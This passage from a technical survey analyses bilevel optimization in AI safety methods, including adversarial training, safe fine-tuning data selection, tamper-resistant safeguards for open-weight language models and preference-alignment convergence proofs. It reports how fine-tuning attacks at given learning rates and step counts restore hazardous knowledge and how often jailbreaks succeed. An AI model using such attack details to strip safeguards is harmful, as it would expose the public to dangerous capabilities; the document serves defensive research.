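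Chatbots pose the same problem with a larger search space, since an attacker can try any prompt to get the model to comply with a harmful request. *MixAT* (2025), by Csaba Dékány, Stefan Balauca and colleagues, combines attacks on real text with faster attacks on word vectors during training. It counts a request as broken if at least one test attack succeeds. By this measure, earlier defences failed on more than 50% of requests and MixAT failed on fewer than 20%. The measure can only underestimate the true worst case, because an untested attack may succeed where the tested ones failed.

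### Robustness without a general proof

Defenders of adversarial training can point to its record. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact, but that adversarial training seems to work well in practice against the type of perturbation used in training. Mądry and colleagues published their networks and invited others to break them. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein attacked the CIFAR-10 network with their new AutoAttack, and the network still classified about 44% of the test images correctly, close to the 45.8% originally reported.

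Later networks have done considerably better. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack by using more computation and large amounts of synthetic training data. Their scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and they estimated that human accuracy on the attacked pictures levels off near there too.

This is better evidence of robustness than any of the convergence theorems above, because it comes from people trying to break the finished networks. It covers only the disturbances and data tested. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) showed that for some visible disturbances, adversarial training helps when data are plentiful but can lower robust accuracy when data are scarce. Solving the min-max problem perfectly on the training images would not prevent this, because the loss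 covers only those images.

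## Exact lower-level solutions in bilevel learning

In adversarial training, the attacker maximizes the same loss that the developer minimizes, so a small shift in the attacker's best perturbation has no first-order effect on the robust loss, and the developer's gradient can ignore it. This no longer holds when the lower level has its own objective. Suppose a developer wants to choose fine-tuning data that keeps the model safe. Training minimizes the fine-tuning loss, but the developer cares about a separate safety loss. Changing the data changes the trained model, and the hypergradient (the gradient of the safety loss with respect to the data selection) has to account for that change.

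### Deriving the hypergradient

The problem is again to minimize F(θ, φ*(θ)), where φ*(θ) minimizes G(θ, φ) over φ. Write F_θ and F_φ for the gradients of F with respect to θ and φ, and G_φ for the gradient of G with respect to φ. At an unconstrained minimum,

G_φ(θ, φ*(θ)) = 0.

If this holds for every θ near the current one, the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to θ is also zero. Since θ appears in two places, the chain rule gives

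B + H · ∂φ*/∂θ = 0,

where H is the Hessian of G in φ, and B records how G_φ changes with θ when φ stays fixed. Solving for ∂φ*/∂θ and inserting it into the formula for the hypergradient gives

hypergradient = F_θ − BᵀH⁻¹F_φ.

The derivation treats φ* as a function, so each θ needs a single solution, or at least a smooth rule for picking one. H must also be invertible, so G must have curvature in every direction at the solution. Strong convexity provides both. G is strongly convex in φ with constant μ > 0 if it exceeds each of its tangents by at least μ/2 times the squared distance from the point of tangency. Every eigenvalue of H is then at least μ.

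The two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)² has neither property. Its solutions are all the points on the curve ab = 1, and at (1, 1) the eigenvalues of H are 4 and 0. Both levels of BLUR, the unlearning method, share the same weights, so it needs no hypergradient and avoids this difficulty.

### How an error in the lower level grows

Let the lower-level objective be G(θ, φ) = (μ/2)φ² − θφ and the upper-level objective be F = ½(φ − 1)². The lower-level solution is φ* = θ/μ, and the hypergradient is (φ* − 1)/μ. A developer whose lower-level solution is off by e gets a hypergradient that is off by e/μ.

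A small μ also makes the error hard to detect, because the developer sees the slope of G, which is only μe. If μ = 0.01 and θ = 0.005, the solution is φ* = 0.5 and the hypergradient is −50. At φ = 1.5 the slope of G is only 0.01, so a developer might well stop there. The hypergradient computed at that point is +50, so the next step moves θ in the wrong direction.

H is constant in this example. If it varies with φ, inverting it at the wrong point adds an error that can grow like 1/μ². *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) derives constants with terms in both 1/μ and 1/μ².

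Weak convexity also slows the search for φ*. Gradient descent with step size 1/L multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most 1 − μ/L per step. With L = 1 and μ = 0.01, this bound guarantees a reduction of only about 40% after 50 steps.

Many methods avoid inverting H by unrolling, which means differentiating through the inner training steps. To save memory, they may unroll only the last few steps. In the example with μ = 0.01 and inner steps of size 1, the true sensitivity ∂φ*/∂θ is 100, but unrolling ten steps gives 9.6.

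### An assumption conceded to fail

Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, considers systems in which one AI agent delegates subtasks to others. The upper level learns a weight λ between 0 and 1 for each situation, and the lower level finds the delegation policy that minimizes

λ · (safety loss) + (1 − λ) · (efficiency loss).

Sun proves that gradient descent on the lower level converges linearly if this sum is strongly convex in the policy, but concedes that the assumption may not hold when the policy is a deep network, as it is in the planned experiments. Sun mentions seeing linear convergence in practice, but this version of the manuscript contains no experimental results.

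The assumption fails even for simpler policies. Both losses are averages over the policy's decisions, so they are linear in its probabilities and have no curvature. If the policy instead assigns scores to two options with losses 0 and 1, the average loss is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the second option's score minus the first's. This curves upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z.

Sun considers 50 inner steps sufficient, with L/μ on the order of 10 to 100. After 50 steps, the theorem guarantees that the squared distance to the solution is at most 0.5% of its initial value if L/μ is 10, but only that it is at most 61% if L/μ is 100.

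The upper level minimizes the same weighted sum as the lower level and is free to choose λ. If some policy avoids unsafe decisions altogether, setting λ = 1 everywhere brings the sum to zero, its minimum. An exact solution would therefore give efficiency no weight in any situation, whereas Sun intends λ to rise and fall with the risk.

### A jump in the upper-level objective

If G is convex but not strongly convex, a tiny change in θ can move the solution a long way. *Accelerated Fully First-Order Methods for Bilevel and Minimax Optimization* (2024) gives a simple example:

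F = θ² + φ, G = −θφ, with φ between −1 and 1.

The lower-level solution is φ = 1 when θ is positive and φ = −1 when θ is negative. The upper-level objective is therefore θ² + 1 for positive θ and θ² − 1 for negative θ.

Gradient descent from θ = 0.5 follows the slope 2θ, so θ approaches zero and the objective falls towards 1. The hypergradient eventually falls below any positive tolerance, although θ = −0.001 would lower the objective to almost −1.

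At θ = 0, every φ solves the lower level, so the value of the upper-level objective depends on which solution is chosen. Most of the theory is optimistic, meaning that it assumes the solution that is best for the upper level, here φ = −1. The pessimistic choice is φ = 1. Optimism is hard to justify in safety work because, if several fine-tuned models fit the data equally well, the fine-tuning loss does not favour the safest one.

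### The ladder of assumptions

Several assumptions lie between strong convexity and convexity alone. The last column of the table gives the order of computation, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, needed to reach a hypergradient of length ε.

| Assumption on G in φ | Lower-level solution | Upper-level objective | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | one, moving at most in proportion to θ | smooth | 1/ε², or 1/ε⁴ with noisy gradients |
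| Uniform convexity, exponent p | one, possibly moving much faster than θ | differentiable if F is flat enough | 1/ε^(5p−6) with noisy gradients |
| PL condition, also after adding a little of F | possibly many | smooth | 1/ε², or 1/ε⁶ with noise at both levels |
| Convexity alone | possibly many, can jump | can jump | no general guarantee |

Uniform convexity requires G to exceed each of its tangents by at least μ/p times the pth power of the distance from the point of tangency. With p = 2 this is strong convexity, and a larger p lets G be flatter near its minimum. Wu and colleagues give the example G = φ⁴/4 − φ sin θ, where p = 4 and the minimizing φ is the cube root of sin θ. Moving θ from 0 to 0.001 moves this solution by 0.1. At θ = 0 the Hessian at the solution is zero, so the usual formula, which inverts the Hessian, is undefined.

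Wu and colleagues recover a hypergradient by also restricting F. With F = φ³, the upper-level objective is sin θ. Their assumptions exclude F = φ, which would make the objective the cube root of sin θ, whose slope at zero is infinite. For p = 4, the computation grows like 1/ε¹⁴, which at ε = 0.1 is ten billion times the figure for p = 2. They do not know whether a better rate is possible, and they acknowledge that their algorithm needs p in advance. Their main experiment trains a recurrent neural network, whose loss is not convex in its weights.

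The PL condition allows many solutions, which suits neural networks better, but still rules out stationary points that are not global minima. If only G satisfies it, the upper-level objective can still have kinks. For example, let φ have two components, with G = φ₂² and F = (φ₁² − 1)² + θφ₁. G satisfies the condition and leaves φ₁ free. The optimistic choice of φ₁ is near −1 for small positive θ and near 1 for small negative θ, so the objective is close to −|θ| and has a kink at zero. *Select-then-differentiate* (2026) proves, for a local form of the condition, that the hypergradient exists and is continuous if only one lower-level solution is best for the upper level.

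Chen, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization*, exclude such kinks by assuming that cF + G satisfies the PL condition for every small c ≥ 0. *Set Smoothness Unlocks Clarke Hyper-stationarity in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes assumptions of this kind as strong. Under Chen, Xu and Zhang's assumptions, the computation grows like κ⁴/ε², where κ is a condition number that rises as μ falls. This is 10¹⁰ for κ = 100 and ε = 0.1. With noise at both levels, the computation grows like κ¹²/ε⁶, which is 10³⁰ for the same values.

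Chen and colleagues prove two negative results assuming only convexity. Even when φ is unconstrained, the upper-level objective can jump, as in the example above, and so may have no stationary point. Where a hypergradient exists, standard algorithms may never detect it.

The proof of the second result uses a chain of 2TK numbers as the lower-level variable, for an algorithm with T outer steps of K inner steps each. The lower-level loss pulls the first number towards a small positive target and every other number towards its neighbours. All the numbers start at zero, and each gradient step can make only one more of them nonzero. The upper-level objective depends only on the second half of the chain, which is still zero when the algorithm stops. The computed hypergradient is zero throughout, while the true one at the starting point is 1. The result covers every algorithm that changes a coordinate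 only after some gradient in that coordinate has been nonzero, including the usual hypergradient and penalty methods.

With T = 1,000 and K = 64, the chain has 128,000 links. Its loss is strongly convex, but μ is only about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, so it is an extreme case of the error growth described above. In a neural network, a single gradient usually reaches almost all the weights. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee but does not show that any given fine-tuning problem is hard.

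Theorists have tried to work around these results with conditions that need to hold only near a solution. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), for example, allows a merely convex lower level but assumes a curvature condition at the relevant minimizer. Constraints also cause difficulties. In *On the Nature of Regularity Assumptions in Bilevel Optimization*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2026) prove that for some constrained problems no sufficiently small perturbation makes the standard regularity conditions hold at every θ. A random perturbation makes them hold at almost every θ, but the hypergradient formulas remain ill-conditioned throughout a neighbourhood of each θ where they fail.

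Fine-tuning a language model is not a convex problem, so it falls below the bottom row of the table. *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems* (2025) points out that many methods for such problems accept local minima or stationary points of the lower level in place of exact solutions. Their theorems, like BLUR's, then apply only to this substitute. SAIL, a preference-alignment method covered in the next section, instead uses a formula for the lower-level solution.

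### Penalty methods

Penalty methods avoid inverting H by letting θ and φ vary together and charging for any failure to solve the lower level:

minimize over θ and φ F(θ, φ) + ρ[G(θ, φ) − G*(θ)],

where G*(θ) is the lowest value of G for that θ and ρ is the penalty weight. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of G* is the gradient of G with respect to θ at a lower-level minimizer. First derivatives are therefore enough, but the method still needs the minimizer.

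*Beyond Value Functions* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with upper-level objective F = θ² + 10φ and lower-level objective G = (φ − θ + 1)². The lower-level solution is φ = θ − 1, so the true objective is θ² + 10θ − 10, whose minimum is −35 at θ = −5. When ρG is added to F as a penalty, the best φ is 5/ρ below the lower-level solution, and the penalized objective is 25/ρ below the true one. In general the error is of order 1/(μρ), so a flatter lower level (smaller μ) needs a larger penalty.

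The researchers use the example to test a shortcut that omits the penalty term when updating θ. The slope is then 2θ, so the run ends at θ = 0, where the true objective is −10. The same shortcut worked well when they fine-tuned language models. They prove that it converges if F changes little with φ near the lower-level solution.

Most of these theorems guarantee only convergence to a stationary point. *Unlocking Global Optimality in Bilevel Optimization* (Xiao and Chen, 2024) gives conditions under which a penalty method reaches the global minimum. The theorem requires smoothness, a PL condition on G, and a PL condition on the penalized objective, either in θ and φ jointly or in each separately.

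Good behaviour of F and G on their own does not ensure this. In one of their examples,

F = ½(θ − 2 sin φ)² and G = ½(θ − φ)²

both satisfy the PL condition jointly in θ and φ, and the only lower-level solution is φ = θ. The resulting objective, ½(θ − 2 sin θ)², is zero at θ = 0 but has a local minimum of about 15.7 near θ = 7.33. Xiao and Chen describe the penalized landscape as better. With ρ = 10, however, it still has a poor local minimum of about 14.2, near θ = 6.82 and φ = 7.33.

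Researchers therefore have to prove the condition separately for each problem. Xiao and Chen prove it for two problems, both with linear models and squared error. One is data hyper-cleaning, which learns weights for noisy training examples so that a model trained on the weighted examples does well on clean data. Selecting safe fine-tuning data has the same form, but with a language model instead of a linear one.

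### Selecting safe fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning can weaken a language model's safety training even when the new data look harmless. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a provider who fine-tunes models on customers' data and has a set of safe demonstrations. Each customer example i receives a weight wᵢ. The lower level trains the model on the weighted examples, and the upper level chooses the weights so that the trained model has a low loss on the safe demonstrations. The provider then fine-tunes on only the examples with the highest weights.

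SEAL uses a penalty method with two copies of the model. The first copy trains on the safe demonstrations and the weighted examples, and the second trains on the weighted examples alone. If the first copy fits an example worse than the second does, the example probably conflicts with the safe data, so SEAL lowers its weight. For instance, a harmful example with a loss of 0.5 in the first copy and 0.2 in the second would lose weight, but a hard mathematics problem with a loss of 2.0 in both would not.

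This update is exact only if the second copy has solved the lower-level problem, but in SEAL that copy takes one gradient step per update. Shen and colleagues also assume the conditions of Danskin's theorem without verifying them for language models.

Keeping a second copy takes a lot of memory, so they offer a variant without one. They assume that a large enough model can fit every example with almost zero loss, which makes G* almost zero whatever the weights are. The update then uses only the first copy's loss. Starting from equal weights, it now pushes the mathematics problem's weight down four times as hard as the harmful example's.

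Under this assumption, a model that fits every example perfectly minimizes the weighted loss for any positive weights, so the set of lower-level solutions does not depend on the weights and every choice of positive weights is equally good. The assumption that justifies the less computationally demanding algorithm therefore removes the bilevel problem the algorithm was meant to solve. The algorithm is then a heuristic that favours examples a safety-trained model already fits well. This may often be a sensible filter, but bilevel theory does not justify relying on it.

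When the weights must sum to 1, the heuristic also tends to concentrate the weight on the examples with the lowest loss. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which uses the same near-zero-loss approximation, describes weights that concentrate on a small subset while the rest approach zero, so their ranking becomes unreliable. It adds a regularizer to spread the weights out.

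*Safety at One Shot* (2026) uses a penalty-based bilevel method to pick a single safety example for repairing a fine-tuned model. It also adds a regularizer, partly to ensure strong convexity and partly to encourage a sparse selection. The sparsity goal implies that the regularizer acts on the selection weights, and a term in those weights cannot make the training loss convex in the model's parameters.

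Shen and colleagues found that SEAL raised win rates over random selection by 8.5% and 9.7% on two language models, and that a selector trained with one model can work for another. These results are a reason to use the method, whether or not the lower-level solution was exact.

### Training against simulated tampering

Data selection helps only while the developer controls the fine-tuning. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the model on anything. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR for this situation. Its objective is

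minimize over θ λ₁ · average over attacks of L₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L₂(θ),

where attack(θ) denotes the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack, and λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed positive numbers. To restrict hazardous knowledge, the researchers chose an L₁ that is low when the attacked model is uncertain about hazardous text. L₂ preserves ordinary abilities. Training took 750 outer steps against simulated attacks of 64 steps.

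An exact gradient would require differentiating through all 64 steps of each attack. Tamirisa and colleagues instead write attack(θ) as θ plus a change, and treat the change as independent of θ. They compute the gradient of L₁ at the attacked weights and apply it directly to the original weights.

A quadratic attack loss shows the size of the error. Along a direction with curvature h, a 64-step attack with step size γ multiplies any change in the starting weights by (1 − γh)⁶⁴, while the approximation uses a factor of 1. The true factor is 0.53 for γh = 0.01, 0.001 for γh = 0.1, and 1.9 for γh = −0.01, where the curvature is negative. All these factors are positive, so the approximate update still points downhill in this simple case. In a real network, the curvature changes during the attack, so this is no longer guaranteed.

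The researchers tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, where guessing gives 25%, and on unrelated MMLU questions, with the unlearning method RMU as the baseline.

| Domain | No defence | RMU, before and after attack | TAR, before and after attack | MMLU, no defence and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
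| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR resisted tampering far better than RMU on average, but it lowered the MMLU score by 10.6 percentage points. The gain was smaller for refusing harmful requests. After tampering, 63.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary model.

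The averages can hide complete failures. In biosecurity, the 35.2% average could result if two of the 26 attacks restored the full 70.5% accuracy and the other 24 left it near 32%. An attacker needs only one successful attack. Tamirisa and colleagues report that resistance varied for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of weights, and for some learning rates outside the range used in training.

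Later evaluations were less favourable. Rosati and colleagues cite their own results and a 2024 study by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues as evidence that existing defences of this kind fail under systematic evaluation. In their own tests, they applied the defences to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned each model until it passed 60% on the biosecurity questions or reached 510 steps. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the TAR model's score rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% by the step limit, the best result of any earlier defence at that rate. At 10⁻⁵, it passed 60% after an average of 66 steps, about three times the 20 steps for a model without any defence. The RMU model took 30 steps.

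Even the success at 10⁻⁶ is uncertain, because the attack may have stopped too early. The learning rate times the number of steps roughly indicates how far the weights can move. This product was 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ in the run that TAR withstood and between 6 × 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁴ in the runs at the next three higher rates, where it failed.

### Whether an exact inner solution would have helped

TAR's lower level is unusual because the attacker's loss depends on the attacked weights but not on θ, which only sets the starting point. If that loss has a single minimum, an attacker who trains to convergence reaches it for any θ. The fraction (1 − γh)ᴷ goes to zero as the number of steps K grows, and so does the hypergradient. An exact lower-level solution would therefore leave the developer nothing to optimize.

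When the attack loss is non-convex, different starting weights can lead to different minima, so a developer could look for weights from which every attack gets stuck at a poor minimum. However, Rosati and colleagues cite work showing that such minima are computationally intractable to find. In practice, TAR has to rely on attackers having a limited budget. The 64-step loop is therefore best understood as a model of such an attacker, and real attackers may differ from it.

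The gradient through those 64 steps could still be more accurate. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) needs only approximate lower-level solutions and estimates the missing derivative by changing one upper-level parameter at a time. For a model with eight billion parameters, this would take eight billion simulated attacks per update. The paper's convergence rates also assume that the lower-level error shrinks geometrically. At 10% per update, for example, the error would have to fall to about 0.003% of its initial size after 100 updates, but an attack of fixed length does not improve in this way.

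A better gradient would lower the same objective further, but the objective would still cover only the attacks in the training set. It also averages over those attacks, so it can be low even if the model fails against a rare one. Training can also lower a poorly chosen objective without making the model resistant to attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high attacker loss directly, the model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. They fixed this by changing L₁ and left the gradient approximation as it was.

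The re-evaluation supports the same conclusion. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, TAR failed after about 66 steps, almost exactly the length of the attacks it had trained against, so it isn't clear that a longer inner loop would have prevented the failure. In their own tests, Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was weak against kinds of attack that its training had covered poorly, and they showed that targeted retraining can fix such weaknesses. Neither study compared exact with approximate gradients, so some of the weakness may still come from poor optimization. But the available evidence mostly points to the narrow range of simulated attackers as the cause, and a real attacker can choose a method after the developer has published the weights and can no longer patch them.

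## Convergence proofs for preference alignment of language models

In preference alignment, developers train a language model towards the responses that people prefer. The lower-level problem then has an exact analytical solution, so a convergence theorem can avoid the errors that come from solving it approximately. The published proofs still depend on the policy class, the set of input-to-output distributions that the analysed model can represent. These classes are simpler than those of deployed language models.

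### From two levels to one

A policy π gives each response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). Annotators compare pairs of responses. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, each response has a reward r(x, y), and annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). For example, they prefer a response whose reward is 2.2 higher about 90% of the time. In online alignment, annotators compare responses sampled from the current policy, so the policy affects the data that developers use to estimate the reward.

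*SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a bilevel problem. The lower level finds the best policy for a given reward:

maximize over π: average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model and β a positive constant. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over responses drawn from π, and it measures how far π has moved. The upper level looks for the reward that best predicts people's choices between responses from that policy.

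If π may be any distribution, the lower-level solution is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. For two equally likely responses with a reward gap of 0.2 and β = 0.1, the better one ends up with a probability of 88%. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. SAIL can therefore drop the reward and maximize a single-level objective over the weights θ:

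J(θ) = average of log σ(βh), with h = log[π_θ(y_w | x)/π₀(y_w | x)] − log[π_θ(y_l | x)/π₀(y_l | x)].

Both responses come from π_θ, and annotators preferred y_w to y_l. This reduction is exact even for a neural network, because every policy with positive probabilities is optimal for the reward β log(π_θ/π₀). The developer needs no inner loop or hypergradient, but J still depends on θ through both h and the distribution of the pairs.

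### Log-linear policies

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, set out to supply the convergence theory that SAIL lacked. They assume a log-linear policy,

π_θ(y | x) proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)),

where ψ(x, y) is a fixed vector of features with length at most 1. They also keep θ within a fixed distance of the starting weights θ₀. Finally, they assume that the Fisher information matrix, here the covariance of the features under the policy, has no eigenvalue below some positive number. This means that every change in the weights has a noticeable effect on the policy.

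For a log-linear policy, h = (θ − θ₀) · (ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l)), which is linear in θ. With a fixed set of pairs, maximizing J is then ordinary logistic regression, so J is concave. Online sampling can destroy this concavity because the pairs change with θ.

Suppose, for example, that there is one prompt with two responses, A with feature 1 and B with feature 0. The starting model gives A with probability 10%, people prefer A to B 90% of the time, and β = 0.1. When both samples are the same response, the comparison is a coin toss and contributes −log 2 to J. A model that always answers A therefore scores no better than the starting model. J is highest when A has a probability of about 66%, although solving the lower-level problem with the true reward would raise it to almost 100%. Even a proof of convergence to the global maximum of J would not guarantee the policy that is optimal under the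 true reward.

### The concavity theorem and its error

Under Theorem 1 of Wu and colleagues, J is strongly concave within distance B of θ₀ if βB is below about 0.174. At β = 0.1, the radius is about 1.74. Within that radius, the odds between two responses can change by a factor of at most about 32, so if there are only two possible responses and they start equally likely, neither's probability can fall below about 3%.

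The number 0.174 is the point at which

f(x) = log(2 + e²ˣ + e⁻²ˣ) − e²ˣ, with x = βB,

reaches zero. The proof obtains f by bounding four parts of the second derivative separately, but one of the bounds has the wrong sign. With the correct sign, f(x) becomes −2x − e²ˣ, which is negative for every radius, and the proof no longer establishes concavity anywhere.

The theorem itself is also false. The example with responses A and B satisfies its assumptions, but the second derivative of J at the starting weights is about +0.011, so J curves upwards there. The PL condition also fails, because J has a local minimum, where the slope is zero, about 1.1 from the starting weights in the direction that makes A less likely.

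### What the penalty changes

SAIL-RevKL, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, maximizes

J(θ) − γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ),

where π_ref is usually the starting model and γ is now the weight of the penalty. For a log-linear policy, the second derivative of this divergence is the Fisher matrix. On a bounded set, a large enough γ therefore outweighs any upward curvature in J. This idea survives the sign error, but the required γ changes.

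Under the printed formula, γ = 0.1 raises the limit on βB only from 0.174 to 0.184, and raising it to 1 requires a γ of about 20.5. Once the sign and a doubled factor of 2 are corrected, the argument requires γ > 2e^(2βB) + 4βB, which is more than 2 even for a tiny region. These values are sufficient, but much smaller ones may also work. In the two-response example, γ = 0.13 makes the objective concave everywhere within the radius of 1.74.

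The penalty also moves the solution. In the example, A has a probability of 28% at the maximum with γ = 0.13, compared with 66% without the penalty. Wu and colleagues bound the distance between the two maximizers by γG/μ, where G is a bound on the penalty's gradient and μ measures the curvature of the regularized objective. This bound can still be large when γ is small, if μ is small too. The direction of the divergence matters for safety, because KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) grows without limit as the probability under π_θ of any response that π_ref sometimes gives approaches zero. If the starting model occasionally gives a harmful answer, the penalty works against removing it completely.

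Given strong concavity, Wu and colleagues state that the gap to the maximum shrinks by a constant factor per step, apart from sampling noise. Their factor is (L/μ)(1 − 2ημ + η²L²), where η is the step size. Even at the best η, it equals L/μ − μ/L, which is below 1 only if L is less than about 1.62 times μ. A companion theorem about the distance to the maximizer lacks the extra L/μ and gives a linear rate for any L. But how fast that rate is depends on L, and for β = 0.1, a radius of 1.74 and γ = 0.1, their formula gives L ≈ 39. They call the derived constant too large for a meaningful rate and assume a smaller one.

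### Which experiments match the theorem

Wu and colleagues tested SAIL-RevKL mainly by fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a product of two small trainable matrices to a layer's weights. In other experiments they trained only the final linear layer. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged a model's answer better than the preferred answer in the data set. DPO (direct preference optimization) is a common method that learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. The last-layer figures for SAIL-RevKL are the best of three values of γ.

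| Data and model | Trained weights | DPO | SAIL | SAIL-RevKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Qwen 0.5B | LoRA | 26% | 29% | 43% |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen 0.5B | LoRA | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| UltraFeedback, Phi-3 3.8B | LoRA | 11% | 15% | 30% |
| UltraFeedback, LLaMA-3 8B | LoRA | 22% | 23% | 34% |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen 0.5B | last layer | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| UltraFeedback, Phi-3 3.8B | last layer | 13% | 16% | 23% |
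| UltraFeedback, LLaMA-3 8B | last layer | 0% | 5% | 13% |

PKU-SafeRLHF tests the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraFeedback tests general quality. The safety result therefore comes from the PKU-SafeRLHF experiment, which used LoRA. Wu and colleagues say that LoRA does not match their assumptions. LoRA multiplies trainable weights by one another, as the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)² does.

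SAIL-RevKL won more often than SAIL in every row, but for Phi-3 with last-layer training it also lost more often (43% versus 40%), because there were fewer ties. With LoRA, Phi-3's average score relative to the reference answers worsened from −0.15 to −0.30. All the win rates are whole percentages, so the tests may have used only 100 prompts, in which case a rise from 1% to 4% could be due to chance.

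### The defence of log-linear theory

Wu and colleagues defend the log-linear assumption by noting that transformers normalize their features, which keeps them bounded, and that training only the last layer is an established practice that can match full fine-tuning when the data change. They describe their last-layer experiments as the closest counterpart to the theory.

The match is only partial, because last-layer training makes the model log-linear for each token but not for the whole response. Suppose one response is "Sorry" and the other is "I can". Let the only trainable weight θ be the score of "can" after "I", and let the only alternative token there have score 0. The log-probability of "I can" then contains θ − log(1 + e^θ). The logarithm comes from normalizing the second token's probability, and "Sorry" has no matching term to cancel it. So h is curved in θ, and J can be non-concave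 even for a fixed set of pairs.

The Fisher assumption also fails. Adding the same vector to the output weights of every token changes all scores equally and leaves the policy unchanged, so the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix is zero. This is easy to fix because the gradient has no component in those directions, so the analysis can leave them out. The bound on the features matters more, because a normalized feature vector with 4,096 entries of typical size 1 has length 64, which would shrink the claimed radius from 1.74 to about 0.027.

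The theory also gives little help in choosing γ. It correctly suggests that the penalty adds curvature, but Wu and colleagues tested values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, all far below the corrected threshold of 2. They found by trial that 0.01 worked best for Qwen and 0.1 for the other two models. They did not measure concavity or the rate of convergence, so the higher win rates may have another cause, such as the trained model staying closer to a capable starting model.

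For general neural networks, they prove a weaker result about plain SAIL. J starts at −log 2 and can never exceed 0. With exact smoothness assumed, a step size η of at most 1/(2L) and batches of b examples, this gives

average squared gradient ≤ 8 log 2/(ηT) + 6s²/b,

where s² bounds the sampling variance and the gradient takes the limits on θ into account. With L = 1,000, η = 1/2,000 and 10,000 steps, the first term is about 1.1. The result guarantees only approximate stationarity.

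### When annotators' preferences are slightly wrong

Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, extend SAIL to the case where every preference probability may be wrong by up to ρ. For one pair of responses, let p be the probability that people prefer the first. The loss is

−p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh),

which is linear in p with slope −βh. The worst error therefore adds exactly ρβ|h|. This step holds for any policy, including a neural network.

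The convergence proof, by contrast, needs a log-linear policy, a finite set of responses, a bounded set of weights and an assumed smoothness constant. Even then the penalty is not convex. For two responses with features 1 and 0 and a starting weight of 0, the average of |h| is 0 at θ = 0, 0.39 at θ = 1 and 0.42 at θ = 2, so the middle value is well above the average of the outer two. As θ grows further, the penalty falls back toward zero, because the model almost always gives the same response twice. A policy that always gives one answer therefore incurs no penalty, whatever that answer is.

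Li, Gaur and Aggarwal prove instead that the objective F is weakly convex, which means that adding a large enough multiple of ‖θ‖² makes it convex. They measure progress on a smoothed version called the Moreau envelope:

minimum over u of F(u) + ‖u − θ‖²/(2s).

For F(x) = |x| and s = 1, the slope of F at x = 0.01 is 1, but the envelope's slope is 0.01, which correctly reflects that a minimum is close. In general, a small envelope gradient means that an almost stationary point of F lies nearby. For an iterate chosen at random from the run, reducing the expected squared envelope gradient to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. This result is weaker than the global convergence claimed for SAIL-RevKL, but it does not depend on concavity.

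The theory also requires the permitted error, ρ, to be smaller than the probability of the less popular choice in every possible comparison. If annotators would reject some dangerous answer 99.9% of the time, ρ must be below 0.001 for all comparisons, including those on which people often disagree.

### Convex in distributions, not in weights

Safe RLHF maximizes helpfulness under a limit on average harm. This problem is convex if the developer can choose the probability of each answer directly, because average scores are linear in the probabilities and the KL term is convex. If two policies satisfy the constraint, so does a policy that picks one of them at random for each answer.

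Averaging the weights of two networks, unlike mixing their policies, can violate a safety constraint that both networks satisfy. Suppose a network refuses a harmful request with probability σ(ab), where a and b are its weights. At (2, 2) and (−2, −2) it refuses 98% of the time, but halfway between them, at (0, 0), it refuses only half the time. The midpoint therefore violates a constraint that allows at most 30% unsafe answers, although both endpoints satisfy it. Mixing the two policies would still give 98% refusals.

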